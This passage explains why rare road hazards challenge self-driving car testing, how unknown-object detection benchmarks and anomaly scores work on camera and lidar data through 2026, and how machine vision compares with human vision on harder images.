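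In the first example there are 100 kinds of surprise. The company's cars meet each kind about ten times, and with luck the company fixes them all. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The cars still meet about 1,000 surprises during the test, but almost all are of different kinds, and 99% of the kinds remain unseen. Fixing every kind the company found only increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

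### What a heavy tail does

Real hazards are unlikely to be equally common. Loose tyres on the road probably outnumber loose armchairs, which outnumber loose pianos. Koopman addressed this in a position paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*. In the abstract, which he posted in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warns that if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, it could be impossible to make the cars acceptably safe by driving them and fixing what fails. In such a distribution, the rare kinds together account for a substantial share of encounters.

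If the frequency of the kth most common kind of hazard is proportional to k^(−1.25), and the overall rate stays at one hazard every 1,000 miles, the most common kind turns up about every 4,600 miles, the 100th about every 1.5 million and the 10,000th about every 460 million. The list of kinds has no end, so the useful measure is the share of encounters that involve a kind not seen before.

1. After N miles, the car has probably met the kinds that occur more than once in N miles, and probably not the rarer ones. Call the rank at the boundary K.
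2. The frequency at the boundary is 1/N. Since frequency is proportional to K^(−1.25), K grows in proportion to N^(1/1.25), which is N^0.8.
3. The unseen share is proportional to the sum of k^(−1.25) over all ranks beyond K, which is approximately 4 × K^(−0.25).
4. Replacing K with N^0.8 gives (N^0.8)^(−0.25), which is N^(−0.2).

The unseen share therefore falls slowly, in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.2. To halve it, the company needs 2^(1/0.2) = 2^5 = 32 times as many miles.

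A fuller calculation, which gives each kind its own chance of remaining unseen instead of using a sharp boundary, produces these figures:

| Miles of data | Unseen share, equal frequencies | Miles between unseen kinds | Unseen share, heavy tail | Miles between unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 1,100 | 27% | 3,700 |
| 10 million | 37% | 2,700 | 17% | 5,800 |
| 30 million | 5% | 20,000 | 14% | 7,200 |
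| 100 million | 0.005% | 22 million | 11% | 9,200 |
| 320 million | practically 0% | none expected | 9% | 11,600 |

With a heavy tail, a car that has driven a million miles has met the kinds behind 73% of its encounters, compared with 10% if all kinds are equally common. But going from 10 million to 30 million miles cuts the share of encounters with unseen kinds by only a fifth, whereas with equal frequencies it falls by a factor of seven. This weakens the rapid-improvement argument, because a heavy tail produces quick early progress followed by slow gains. Under a heavy tail, a company that doubled its total mileage every year would need five years to halve the unseen share.

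### How far to trust the calculation

The result depends heavily on the exponent. Halving the unseen share would take four times the data if the frequencies fell as k^(−2), but about 2,000 times if they fell as k^(−1.1). Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fits a power law to rare driving behaviour, but it studies how vehicles behave, so its result cannot supply the exponent for kinds of hazard.

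It is too optimistic to assume that a company needs only one encounter with a surprise to fix the problem. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that surprises can arrive together. Halloween puts many unfamiliar-looking pedestrians on the streets on one evening, and every car in a fleet has the same software defects, so several cars may fail before anyone can fix the defect. They add that a fix can introduce new faults and that engineers may misdiagnose the original one, especially if the remedy is to retrain a model.

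The calculation is too pessimistic in treating every kind of hazard as needing its own fix. Uber's decision to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes should help with anything the software has trouble naming, including things no Uber car had ever met. If engineers can find enough general fixes like this, there may be far fewer separate problems than strange objects. Koopman accepts in his abstract that generalising from recorded cases to whole classes of unusual situations will help. In his later essay on edge cases, he says the aim was only ever to catch enough cases for people to accept the remaining risk.

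People learn to drive without meeting every hazard. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, and in the equal-frequency example would meet only about 6% of the 10,000 kinds. They can cope with the other 94% because they can usually see that something solid is in the way and avoid it, even if they have never seen that kind of object before. Koopman argues for something similar in his abstract. He thinks self-driving cars must be able to detect a surprise and stay safe while they are unsure what it is.

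## Tests and methods for detecting unknown objects, 2016 to 2026

Since at least 2016, researchers have studied how to meet Koopman's requirement that a car detect a surprise before it knows what the surprise is. They show a model objects outside its known classes and check whether it flags them as unknown. On one lidar benchmark, the leading score rose from about 5% to 61% between May 2025 and April 2026, which fits the argument that machine vision is improving rapidly. But when researchers set these models to catch nearly all unknown objects, most of the alarms are still false, because unknown objects make up a tiny share of what a sensor records.

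### What the camera benchmarks contain

A camera benchmark of this kind is a set of road pictures in which people have marked the unknown objects. Most assume a model that learned its classes from Cityscapes, a collection of city street pictures with 19 classes, and count an object as unknown if it fits none of the 19. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, describe RoadAnomaly's 60 pictures, and Nekrasov and colleagues list the sizes and origins of the others:

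| Benchmark | Year | Test pictures | Where the objects come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2016 | 1,068 | Staged on five streets |
| Fishyscapes | 2019 | 275 and 1,000 | Lost and Found again, and objects pasted into Cityscapes |
| RoadAnomaly | 2019 | 60 | Animals, rocks and debris on roads |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | 2021 | 100 and over 300 | Pictures from the web, and objects staged on nine streets |
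| CODA | 2022 | 1,500 | Recordings that other driving datasets already held |

Later tests followed the example of Lost and Found, which used a stereo camera to film 42 kinds of object placed on the road, many of them small. Such images expose the same problem as when a lidar model labelled an armchair "road". Yan and Elger, for example, show a recogniser trained on Cityscapes missing obstacles in the lane.

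Fishyscapes reused some of those pictures and added others made by pasting objects from another image collection into ordinary street scenes. Pasting makes it easy to produce many examples, but Nekrasov and colleagues say that artificial scenes can get the sensor's behaviour or the size of the objects wrong. A model might also learn to detect signs of pasting rather than the object itself.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two sets of pictures, one showing strange objects of all sorts and the other showing small hazards on the road, some at night or in bad weather. The split is useful because a large animal in the middle of a sharp photograph is much easier to find than a small box on wet tarmac, and a single average would hide the difference.

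CODA's data came from ordinary driving, so nobody chose its objects to suit a test. However, some of them, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in a model's training data. Nekrasov and colleagues think this disqualifies CODA as a test of unknown objects. It can still test a model on unusual objects, since a cone that appears only a few times in the training data is still unusual.

Most of these benchmarks score each image separately, although a car's cameras record video. Two datasets from 2022 contain short video sequences. One has 20 sequences with staged objects, and the other has 26 simulated sequences. Yan and Elger describe a larger synthetic video collection that also measures whether a model's alarms are consistent from frame to frame and arrive in time. These measures are closer to what a driver needs, since an alarm that flickers on and off is hard to act on.

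### How the benchmarks keep score

A method gives every pixel or lidar point an anomaly score, and any score above a chosen threshold counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more unknown objects but causes more false alarms. Benchmarks mostly report two numbers that don't depend on one person's choice of threshold.

Average precision (AP), familiar from ImageNet's detection contest, averages the share of correct alarms over all detection rates. To calculate it, sort the points by anomaly score and go down the list. Each time the list reaches an unknown point, note what share of the points so far are unknown, then average those shares. Suppose a scan has ten points, of which two are unknown, and a method ranks those two first and fifth. The shares are 1 out of 1 and 2 out of 5, so

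AP = (1.0 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 70%

The false alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95) fixes the threshold so that it catches 95% of the unknown points:

FPR95 = known points above that threshold ÷ all known points

In the example, the threshold has to be at the fifth-ranked point to include both unknown points. Three of the eight known points rank above it, so FPR95 is 37.5%.

A method that ranks points at random gets an AP roughly equal to the share of points that are unknown. An AP of 5% is therefore no better than chance if one point in 20 is unknown, but about 100 times better than chance if one in 2,000 is. This means AP scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. For example, MaxLogit, a simple method, gets 54% on leftover objects in an older lidar dataset and under 1% on the test that Nekrasov and colleagues built.

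### Anomaly scores from an ordinary recogniser

The methods that need the fewest resources calculate an anomaly score from the output of an already trained closed-set recogniser. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for the common scores.

Maximum softmax probability uses the probabilities that the recogniser assigns to its known classes:

anomaly score = 1 − largest probability

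The toy armchair that got 66% "road" scores 0.34. If the recogniser gives "road" 99%, the score drops to 0.01 and the chair is rated more normal than most of the actual road. The method can also rate familiar things as unusual. At a kerb, a recogniser may give road and pavement 50% each. The kerb then scores 0.5, higher than the armchair, although both classes are familiar. Entropy, a related score that measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, has the same problem with kerbs.

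MaxLogit uses the raw scores from before the softmax step:

anomaly score = −(largest raw score)

If the kerb has raw scores of 8 for both road and pavement, its anomaly score is −8, while the armchair, whose highest raw score is 2, gets −2. A higher anomaly score means a stranger object, so the armchair now correctly ranks above the kerb. MaxLogit still fails when the recogniser gives an unknown object a high raw score. Nekrasov and colleagues show an example in which their lidar model confidently labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle". MaxLogit can also mistake a known but rarely seen class, such as bicycles, for an unknown object if its raw scores tend to be low.

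Energy adds up the evidence for all the classes instead of taking only the largest:

anomaly score = −log(sum of e^z over all known classes)

For the armchair, the energy score is −log(11.212), or −2.42. The sum includes every class, but it is at least as large as its largest term and at most that term times the number of classes. With 19 classes, the energy can therefore differ from the MaxLogit score by at most log(19), or 2.94, which hardly matters when the largest raw score is 20. This is probably why the two methods often fail together. On one lidar network that Yan and colleagues tested, both had an AP of 0.37%.

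"Rejected by all" (RbA) needs a newer type of recogniser, which proposes a set of masks and gives each mask a class. A mask is an outline of a region, and every pixel belongs to it more or less strongly. RbA gives a high anomaly score to pixels that no known-class mask claims. Yan and Elger use a close relative of it, a method called Maskomaly, part of which amounts to this:

anomaly score = the smallest value of 1 − (mask strength × class confidence), over all confident masks

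A pixel that belongs to a "car" mask with strength 0.9 and confidence 0.95 scores 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.15. A pixel outside every confident mask scores 1. The method works well when the recogniser leaves a strange object outside these masks, but if the "road" mask covers the object, it gets one of the lowest scores in the scene.

None of these formulas is consistently best, because their performance depends on the network they are used with. Yan and colleagues applied them to several lidar networks and measured how often a random unknown point got a higher anomaly score than a random known one. Guessing would give 50%. Maximum softmax probability got 79% with one network and 26% with another, while RbA got 68% with the first and 90% with the second. Engineers who switch to a better network may therefore have to choose the anomaly score again.

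### Training on artificial unknowns

Ordinary training doesn't teach a recognition model to be uncertain about objects missing from its training data, so many researchers add artificial unknown objects. For camera images, they usually cut objects out of general image collections, paste them into Cityscapes scenes, and change the training so that the model responds to them differently. According to Yan and Elger, one such method, Meta-OOD, trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly across the known classes for pasted objects. Another, PEBAL, adds an option to abstain from choosing a class.

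This usually helps, but only to the extent that the practice objects resemble the real ones. The training also takes extra work and can worsen recognition of the known classes. Nekrasov and colleagues tried the simplest version on lidar, using leftover objects in existing datasets to teach the model an extra class called "other". *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later tested this version and reported a quality score of 27% for known objects, compared with 53% for the same network without the extra class.

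### Checking with a vision-language model

Yan and Elger add a vision-language model to the camera method and train nothing new. Their system goes through these steps:

1. An existing recogniser outlines the road.
2. The system fills in the outline and looks for gaps, which are places inside the road's boundary that the recogniser did not label as road.
3. It cuts out each gap and passes it to CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pictures and their captions to match images with text.
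4. CLIP compares the cut-out with 19 descriptions of known things, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road", and a few vague ones, such as "something unusual in a driving scene".
5. If one of the known descriptions gets more than 80%, the system gives the patch an anomaly score of 0.05. Otherwise it gets 0.99.

CLIP was trained on far more kinds of object than any driving dataset contains, so using it should reduce false alarms from ordinary cars and pedestrians in the gaps. Yan and Elger report the highest average precision in their comparison on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, and competitive results on the other benchmarks.

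The method's weak point is step 2. If the recogniser labels the chair "road", there is no gap, and the chair is never passed to CLIP. Step 4 also has a version of the closed-set problem, because CLIP's percentages add up to 100% across the listed descriptions. A strange object that fits none of them well can still get more than 80% for the closest one, and the vague descriptions only partly fix this. The system also relies on the 20th of the recogniser's 100 masks being the road mask. Yan and Elger found this by inspection, and it might not hold for another network.

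### On lidar, from 5% to 61% in eleven months

Researchers began studying how to detect unknown objects with lidar later than with cameras. Nekrasov and colleagues released a lidar benchmark, STU, in May 2025. It has 51 sequences for testing and 19 for validation, which researchers can use while developing a method. The team compared existing anomaly scores on one lidar recogniser, Mask4Former-3D. They also tried measuring its uncertainty with an ensemble, which involves training three copies of the network and checking where they disagree, and with Monte Carlo dropout, which involves running part of the same network 50 times with random pieces switched off.

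The ensemble scored highest, with an AP of only 5.17%. Nekrasov and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small number of unknown points, a few dozen in a scan of about 100,000, and to the recogniser's high confidence in its wrong labels. The ensemble probably did best because its three copies sometimes make different mistakes, even when each is confident. On camera pictures, however, MaxLogit scored higher than ensembles.

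In November 2025 Li and Xiang's team at the University of Melbourne doubled the score with Relative Energy Learning. They changed two things. The network got a second set of outputs, so that each known class has a partner that collects evidence against it. The anomaly score compares the two sets:

relative energy = log(sum of e^z over the partner outputs ÷ sum of e^z over the known classes)

A score above zero means that the evidence for "unknown" outweighs the evidence for all known classes combined. To train the partner outputs, the team needed unknown objects in lidar scans. Pasting objects into lidar scans is harder than pasting them into pictures, because the number and spacing of the points have to suit the distance and the sensor, so the team made objects out of the road. Their program picks a patch of road up to 75 cm in radius, pulls its points together towards the sensor, and lifts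 them by 25 to 75 cm.

The same team published Neural Distribution Prior in April 2026, with an AP of 61.31%. Li and colleagues call this more than ten times the previous best, which is true if the previous best is the ensemble's 5.17%, but it is about six times the 10.17% their own team had reached five months earlier.

This method also builds obstacles from the road surface, but gives them more natural shapes. It uses Perlin noise, a technique from computer graphics for drawing smooth random landscapes:

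1. Pick a random spot on the road and take the points around it.
2. Lay a random landscape of hills and hollows over the patch.
3. Keep the points under the highest hills, and lift each one in proportion to the height of its hill.
4. Find the largest connected lump among them and label it "unknown".

The new anomaly score is close to relative energy, but never falls below zero:

extended energy = log(sum of e^z over all outputs ÷ sum of e^z over the known classes)

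If the partner outputs for the toy armchair, whose known-class sum is 11.2, add up to 20, its extended energy is log(31.2 ÷ 11.2), or 1.02. A stretch of ordinary road with a raw score of 8 has a known-class sum of about 2,980, so with the same partner sum its extended energy is 0.007.

The reweighting that gives the method its name is meant to stop rare known classes from looking like unknown ones. During training, the network builds a table of its typical predictions, with one entry for each output. For every new point, it compares the raw scores with this table to calculate a weight of at least 1, then multiplies the anomaly score by that weight. For example, if a bicycle and an armchair both start with an anomaly score of 1.0, weights of 1 and 3 would leave the bicycle at 1.0 and raise the armchair to 3.0. The network learns when to increase the score by training on the same artificial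 lumps.

Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and measured the effect on the validation sequences:

| Version | AP |
|---|---|
| Leftover objects as the only unknowns | 2.09% |
| Leftover objects and lumps, treated alike | 11.03% |
| Lumps only | 67.10% |
| Everything except the reweighting | 58.69% |
| Full method | 74.24% |

The reweighting adds nearly 16 points, but the lumps seem to matter more. Leftover objects made the results worse when the training treated them just like the lumps, which fits the team's warning about memorising these objects. They helped a little when the team used a gentler penalty for them. The reason this method did so much better than Relative Energy Learning, which also trained on raised pieces of road, is less clear. Even without the reweighting, and with the plain energy score, the newer method reached 57% on the validation sequences, compared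 with 11% for the older one. The shape of the lumps is an obvious possible explanation, but the team did not test the two shapes in otherwise identical systems.

The network was trained on lumps of tarmac and then flagged chairs, buckets and surfboards that it had never encountered. One fix therefore covered several kinds of hazard, whereas in the heavy-tail calculation each kind needs its own. A general fix like this would make the long tail shorter than a list of strange objects suggests.

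### How many objects that means

AP counts points, and a driver cares about objects. The STU benchmark therefore also groups neighbouring flagged points and checks the groups against the real objects. An object counts as found if the group and the object overlap by more than half. From the published scores it is possible to work out what share of the groups were real objects:

| Method | AP | FPR95 | Objects found | Groups that were real objects |
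|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.11% | 82% | 2% | 2% |
| RbA | 0.81% | 100% | 24% | 2% |
| MaxLogit | 0.95% | 81% | 26% | 1% |
| "Other" as an extra class | 3.92% | 79% | 18% | 5% |
| Ensemble of three | 5.17% | 58% | 17% | 8% |
| Relative Energy Learning | 10.17% | 22% | 34% | 7% |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61.31% | 3% | 26% | 40% |

Neural Distribution Prior found no more objects than MaxLogit did, but it raised far fewer false alarms. About two in five of the groups it flagged were real objects, compared with one in 90 for MaxLogit. That is a large practical gain, since a car can't brake for 89 false alarms for every real object. By this measure, the new method still found only a quarter of the objects, although its "61%" could be read as meaning that it finds most hazards.

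The measure is strict, because a group that covers 40% of a chair counts as a miss even though it would be enough to make a car slow down. Li and colleagues say their method draws the edges of objects imprecisely, so some of the misses are probably partial detections like this. The method found 50% of the objects in the validation sequences, twice the share in the test, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on which objects and streets are in the sample.

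STU also leaves out much of what makes roads difficult. Of the 70 sequences that contain unknown objects, 68 were staged, at no more than 50 km/h and in clear daytime conditions. Scoring covers only objects within 50 metres that have at least five lidar points.

### Night, rain and snow

The DriveOSS dataset, which Yan and colleagues published in October 2026, adds scenes recorded in darkness, cloud, rain and snow. It has 12,661 lidar scans with pictures from six cameras. The unknown objects include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, shopping carts and bicycle helmets, some staged and some found on the road. The training and test routes do not overlap, so a model can't succeed by memorising the background.

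An object outside the 19 known classes counts as unknown if it lies on or right beside the driving surface. A litter bin that stands permanently on the far side of the pavement is counted as neither known nor unknown. This matches a driver's priorities, but an anomaly score based only on appearance can't distinguish that bin from an identical one on the road.

Yan and colleagues tested several networks with the standard anomaly scores, and LIDO, a method from earlier in 2026. LIDO learns what the network's internal description of each known class typically looks like, then measures how far a new point is from all of them. It trains on no unknown objects, artificial or real. These are some of the results:

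| Network and score | Sensors | AP | FPR95 | Overlap with the true unknown points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask4Former-3D with RbA | Lidar | 12.57% | 100% | 0.32% |
| The same | Lidar and camera | 5.79% | 100% | 0.21% |
| LIDO | Lidar | 4.44% | 32.66% | 1.07% |
| P3Former with RbA | Lidar | 3.53% | 45.94% | 0.51% |
| LCPS with entropy | Lidar | 1.38% | 46.95% | 0.61% |
| The same | Lidar and camera | 1.59% | 54.44% | 0.57% |

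RbA has the best AP, at 12.57%, because it ranks some of the unknown points near the top. But it also has the worst possible FPR95. More than 5% of the unknown points must be at the very bottom of the ranking, presumably because a confident mask covers them, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of them flags every point in the scan. Such a system could give occasional warnings, but nobody could rely on it to catch nearly every unknown point.

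The last column shows the overlap score for unknown points at a fixed threshold. Yan and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the unknown points in the validation sequences, then applied it to the test data. The overlap is the number of points that are both flagged and truly unknown, divided by the number that are either. LIDO scored highest, at 1.07%. But it labelled so many ordinary points "unknown" that its average overlap score for the 19 known classes fell from 41% to 23%.

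The 61% and 12.57% results are not directly comparable. Yan and colleagues did not test Neural Distribution Prior, or any other method that trains on artificial unknowns, and the two benchmarks have different objects and different shares of unknown points. Some methods do appear on both, including LIDO and RbA. On STU's validation sequences, LIDO had an AP of 27.54% and RbA on Mask4Former-3D had 1.64%, but on DriveOSS RbA scored higher than LIDO. Because the ranking of methods can reverse between benchmarks, one good result on STU is weak evidence of how a method would do elsewhere.

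The scores also do not show how much of the difficulty comes from the weather, because they pool all conditions. Clear-weather scans contain 77% of the unknown points in the test, so an anomaly detector that failed completely in rain could still get a respectable score.

### Do cameras help?

Adding camera images to lidar did not reliably help on DriveOSS, even though people would use colour and texture to tell a cardboard box from a bump in the road. Adding a front camera to Mask4Former-3D improved recognition of the known classes by 13 points on ordinary scenes, but worsened it by 3 points on scenes with unknown objects and lowered AP for every anomaly score. For LCPS, adding the camera raised AP slightly. Yan and colleagues suggest that camera features make a network more sensitive to changes in the surroundings. Their networks also used only one of the six cameras.

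*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) had more success on STU, using all eight of STU's cameras. It kept LIDO's scoring rule and drew on relevant parts of the pictures for each patch of the lidar scan. The pictures could change the lidar description of a point by at most 10% of its size. Removing this limit reduced AP on the validation sequences from 35.67% to 18.43%, because the pictures overwhelmed the lidar evidence on which LIDO's rule depends.

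Camera images account for less than 3 points of the gain from 27.54% to 35.67%. Further training on STU data raised LIDO's score to 30.02% without camera images, and a version with the full model's added layers but no images reached 32.99%. Even 35.67% is less than half of the 74.24% that Neural Distribution Prior scored on the same sequences with lidar alone. Zhang and colleagues leave that method out of their comparison.

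Cameras may help mainly when a system uses them cautiously, and a daylight benchmark may make them look better than they are. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that a second sensor alone will solve the problem of unknown objects.

### Why most alarms are false

The test scans in DriveOSS contain about 308 unknown points each on average. Assume that a scan also has 100,000 known points. LIDO's rates then give

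correct flags = 95% of 308 ≈ 292

false flags = 32.66% of 100,000 = 32,660

share of flags that are correct = 292 ÷ (292 + 32,660) ≈ 0.9%

So fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the method catches 95% of the unknown points and wrongly flags only a third of the known ones. Known points outnumber unknown ones by more than 300 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. The assumed figure of 100,000 seems about right, because methods that flagged practically every point on DriveOSS had an overlap of about 0.3%, which is the share of unknown points that the assumption implies.

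The imbalance is worse on STU. Zhang and colleagues count 87,499 unknown points among the 193,879,969 in the validation sequences, or about one in 2,200. At 95% detection, LIDO wrongly flags 67.5 million known points and ReinSeg 20.6 million, so 0.1% of LIDO's flags and 0.4% of ReinSeg's are correct. By the same arithmetic, Neural Distribution Prior, with an FPR95 of 1.43%, would flag about 1,400 known points and 42 unknown ones in each scan, so about 3% of its flags would be correct. For half to be correct at the same detection rate, its FPR95 would have to fall to about 0.04%.

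Neural Distribution Prior can still have an AP of 74% on those sequences because AP averages precision over all detection rates. The points it ranks as most likely to be unknown mostly are, and the false alarms come mainly from trying to detect the last few per cent of unknown points. An engineer could set a higher threshold and get far fewer false alarms, but the system would miss more unknown points. Uber made the same trade-off when it delayed braking by one second. Fear of false alarms is reasonable with numbers like these, but the Tempe crash showed that suppressing true alarms can be fatal.

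The 95% requirement is also a poor match for what a car needs. It is too strict about individual objects, since a car does not need to flag 48 of an armchair's 50 points to avoid it. It is also too lenient about distant objects. A chair at 10 metres returns about 16 times as many points as one at 40 metres, so a method can catch 95% of all unknown points while missing many of the distant objects, which are the ones the car still has time to avoid.

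### What grouping and tracking can recover

False flags look worst when counted by single points, and a car's software would not brake for one point. Grouping points helps because false flags are often scattered or spread flat over the road. Of LIDO's 67.5 million false flags on STU, 65.5 million were on the road surface. Checking whether a group of points stands up from the ground could remove many of these, but would also remove some small objects. Of Neural Distribution Prior's groups, 40% were real objects. This gives an idea of what grouping can achieve, but it isn't directly comparable with the 3% for points, which assumes 95% detection.

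Tracking can reduce errors by combining several scans, because a real object stays where it is. Suppose a method flags a real object in 40% of scans and raises a false alarm at any given harmless spot in 5%. If the car acts only after three alarms in ten scans, and errors in different scans are independent, the chance of responding to the real object rises to 83% and the chance of a false response falls to 1.2%. At ten scans a second, this takes up to one second, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres.

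Errors in successive scans are not independent. A drain cover that looks strange in one scan will probably look strange in the next, and a mask that covers the armchair once is likely to cover it again. The true gain is therefore smaller than in the example. It cannot be measured from these benchmarks because, although Nekrasov and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both recorded continuous sequences, the models they tested took one scan at a time.

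These methods should be fast enough to keep up with a lidar. One that scans ten times a second allows 100 milliseconds to process each scan. The standard anomaly scores add at most a quarter of a millisecond per scan, and LIDO takes 68 milliseconds in total on a desktop graphics card.

### Research models and commercial cars

The models in these tests are not the ones that drive robotaxis. For DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues trained their networks on two public datasets and 2,240 scans of their own, equivalent to less than four minutes of driving. The networks used data from one lidar and at most one camera, far fewer sensors than a Waymo robotaxi has. A company with a fleet can also collect thousands of real examples of strange objects, and can combine a recogniser with tracking, maps and a separate check for solid obstacles.

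All of this suggests that commercial systems detect unknown objects better than the published models do, perhaps by a wide margin, but this is hard to confirm because the companies' own tests are largely private. Nekrasov and colleagues name two lidar datasets that contain real road anomalies, TOR4D and Rare4D, but both are proprietary. Yan and colleagues warn that a good benchmark score would not show that a system is ready for the road, since a model may fail in conditions missing from the data. A bad score for a university's network is equally weak evidence that a robotaxi would hit an unusual object.

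## Machine and human vision compared on harder images, 2018 to 2026

After software passed Karpathy's score on ImageNet, researchers and the popular press claimed that machines had superhuman object recognition, as *OOWL500* (2021) notes. Other researchers tested that claim by changing the pictures, and found that networks trained on ImageNet were far worse than people at naming household objects in odd positions. Larger and more varied training sets have since narrowed the gap, but in late 2026 vision-language models still fail about half the time on some basic visual puzzles that adults find easy.

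### Chairs on their sides

People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. A recogniser trained on such pictures can learn the usual setting along with the chair, and then fail when the setting changes. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to measure this effect. They paid almost 6,000 online workers to photograph things in their own homes. Instructions on each worker's phone specified a randomly chosen room, camera angle and object orientation. The team kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of household object. Most objects were near the centre of the picture, with little or nothing in front of them.

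The team then tested six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 classes the two collections share. They were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet's own pictures of those classes. ResNet, the design that won the 2015 contest, named only 29% of the objects correctly with one guess. Seven people scored about 95% on the slightly different task of saying what objects were in the scene, though this figure was preliminary.

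Newer networks did better than older ones on both collections, but the gap between their scores on the two stayed about the same. Six years of progress on ImageNet had therefore made the networks better at recognising objects but no less dependent on seeing them in their usual setting.

The random instructions also let the team work out what caused the drop. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for backgrounds and camera angles. When the team counted only the favourable conditions, most of the lost accuracy came back.

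Training on some of the new pictures helped, but less each time. The team retrained the last layer of a ResNet on the shared classes:

| ObjectNet pictures per class used in training | Correct with one guess |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

This is a small-scale version of Karpathy's plan for fleet data. The first eight pictures per class added ten points, while going from 16 to 64 added only five. Retraining the whole network might have helped more, so the gains in the table aren't an upper limit for the plan.

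Two later papers, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), argue that the test was unfair. Most ImageNet pictures show a single object, but many ObjectNet pictures show several, so a network might have failed because nothing indicated which one to name. Both papers recommend cutting the object out of the picture first. Clutter probably explains some of the drop, but it can hardly explain why rotating an object made such a difference. Objects also don't come already cut out in the images from a self-driving car's cameras.

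### Photographs chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, took a different approach and collected photographs that a network got wrong. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how they built the collection, called ImageNet-A:

1. Gather unedited photographs that users have uploaded and tagged.
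2. Run a ResNet trained on ImageNet on each one.
3. Delete every photograph that the network names correctly, or gets wrong with low confidence.
4. Remove pictures that show several objects.

That left 7,500 photographs, from 200 of ImageNet's classes, that the network had confidently misnamed. Its score on them is therefore close to zero by design. But *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks with other designs, which played no part in the selection, also do badly on them. Different networks apparently share some weaknesses, so a second network may not catch what the first one misses.

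ImageNet-A is a good test of whether networks have overcome those weaknesses, but a poor way to compare them with people, because its photographs were chosen from those that networks had misclassified. People would also score badly on photographs chosen because people had confidently misnamed them.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) shows how much the choice of test pictures can affect a comparison. In 2016 Ullman and colleagues cropped or coarsened pictures step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by 71 percentage points and machine-vision programs' accuracy fell by only 14. The team concluded that people rely on features that the programs don't use. However, the team had selected the pictures by where people failed. When a machine selected the pictures instead, a network's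 accuracy fell by a fairly large amount and people's fell by a small amount.

*Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) avoids this problem by choosing odd pictures without reference to any model's failures, and includes things that practically everyone can recognise, such as cows and cats. The models and commercial services it tested were still much less accurate than they were on ImageNet. So their weakness on odd pictures in 2023 did not come only from researchers choosing images that models had got wrong.

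### Correcting the answers

ImageNet's single label per picture was also a problem. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), people chose the best name from a short list for each object in 10,000 of the pictures. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had five people judge each label proposed for the 50,000 pictures in the validation set. They kept 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures and discarded the other 3,163 pictures, which had no accepted label.

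Those discarded pictures make up 6% of the set. Some of their original labels may have been correct, but 6% is much larger than the margins by which contestants in 2015 claimed to beat Karpathy. Beyer and colleagues also proposed a fairer score, which counts a model's first guess as right if it matches any accepted label. This removes the main reason for allowing five guesses.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that Shankar and colleagues relabelled 20,000 of the pictures and found that about a fifth had more than one valid label. They also retested people, using five trained labellers. The best networks of 2020 roughly matched the best of the five overall, but people were still ahead on inanimate objects, which are the more important part of the test for a car.

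Corrected labels mostly raised the machines' scores. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that when researchers examined the mistakes advanced models still made, they found that nearly half were valid answers. About 40% were errors that a human reviewer could readily spot. Models also lose accuracy on a replication of the ImageNet test with new photographs, for reasons that remain unclear. By the early 2020s, the claim that machines had matched people on ImageNet was better founded than in 2015, but it still applied only to pictures like ImageNet's.

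### How long a person needs to look

A score is a poor measure of vision if most of the pictures are easy. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how easy the pictures are by showing them to people for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image then replaced the picture to stop the participant's visual system from processing it further. Participants had unlimited time to choose the object's name from a list of 50.

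Seven people saw each picture at each duration. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of them named the object. A picture with a minimum viewing time of 17 milliseconds is easy, and one with a minimum of 10 seconds is hard. The team collected about 200,000 answers on 4,771 pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet.

Almost 90% of what current benchmarks measure comes from pictures that people find easy. People found ObjectNet about as easy as ImageNet, even though its odd angles had lowered the networks' scores by more than 40 points. The hard pictures tended to show atypical objects, poor lighting or partly hidden objects, all of which a driver might face.

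A made-up example shows how a test like this can mislead. Suppose that 90% of the pictures are easy, and that a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right:

total = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

A new version gets 99% of the easy pictures right and is no better on the hard ones:

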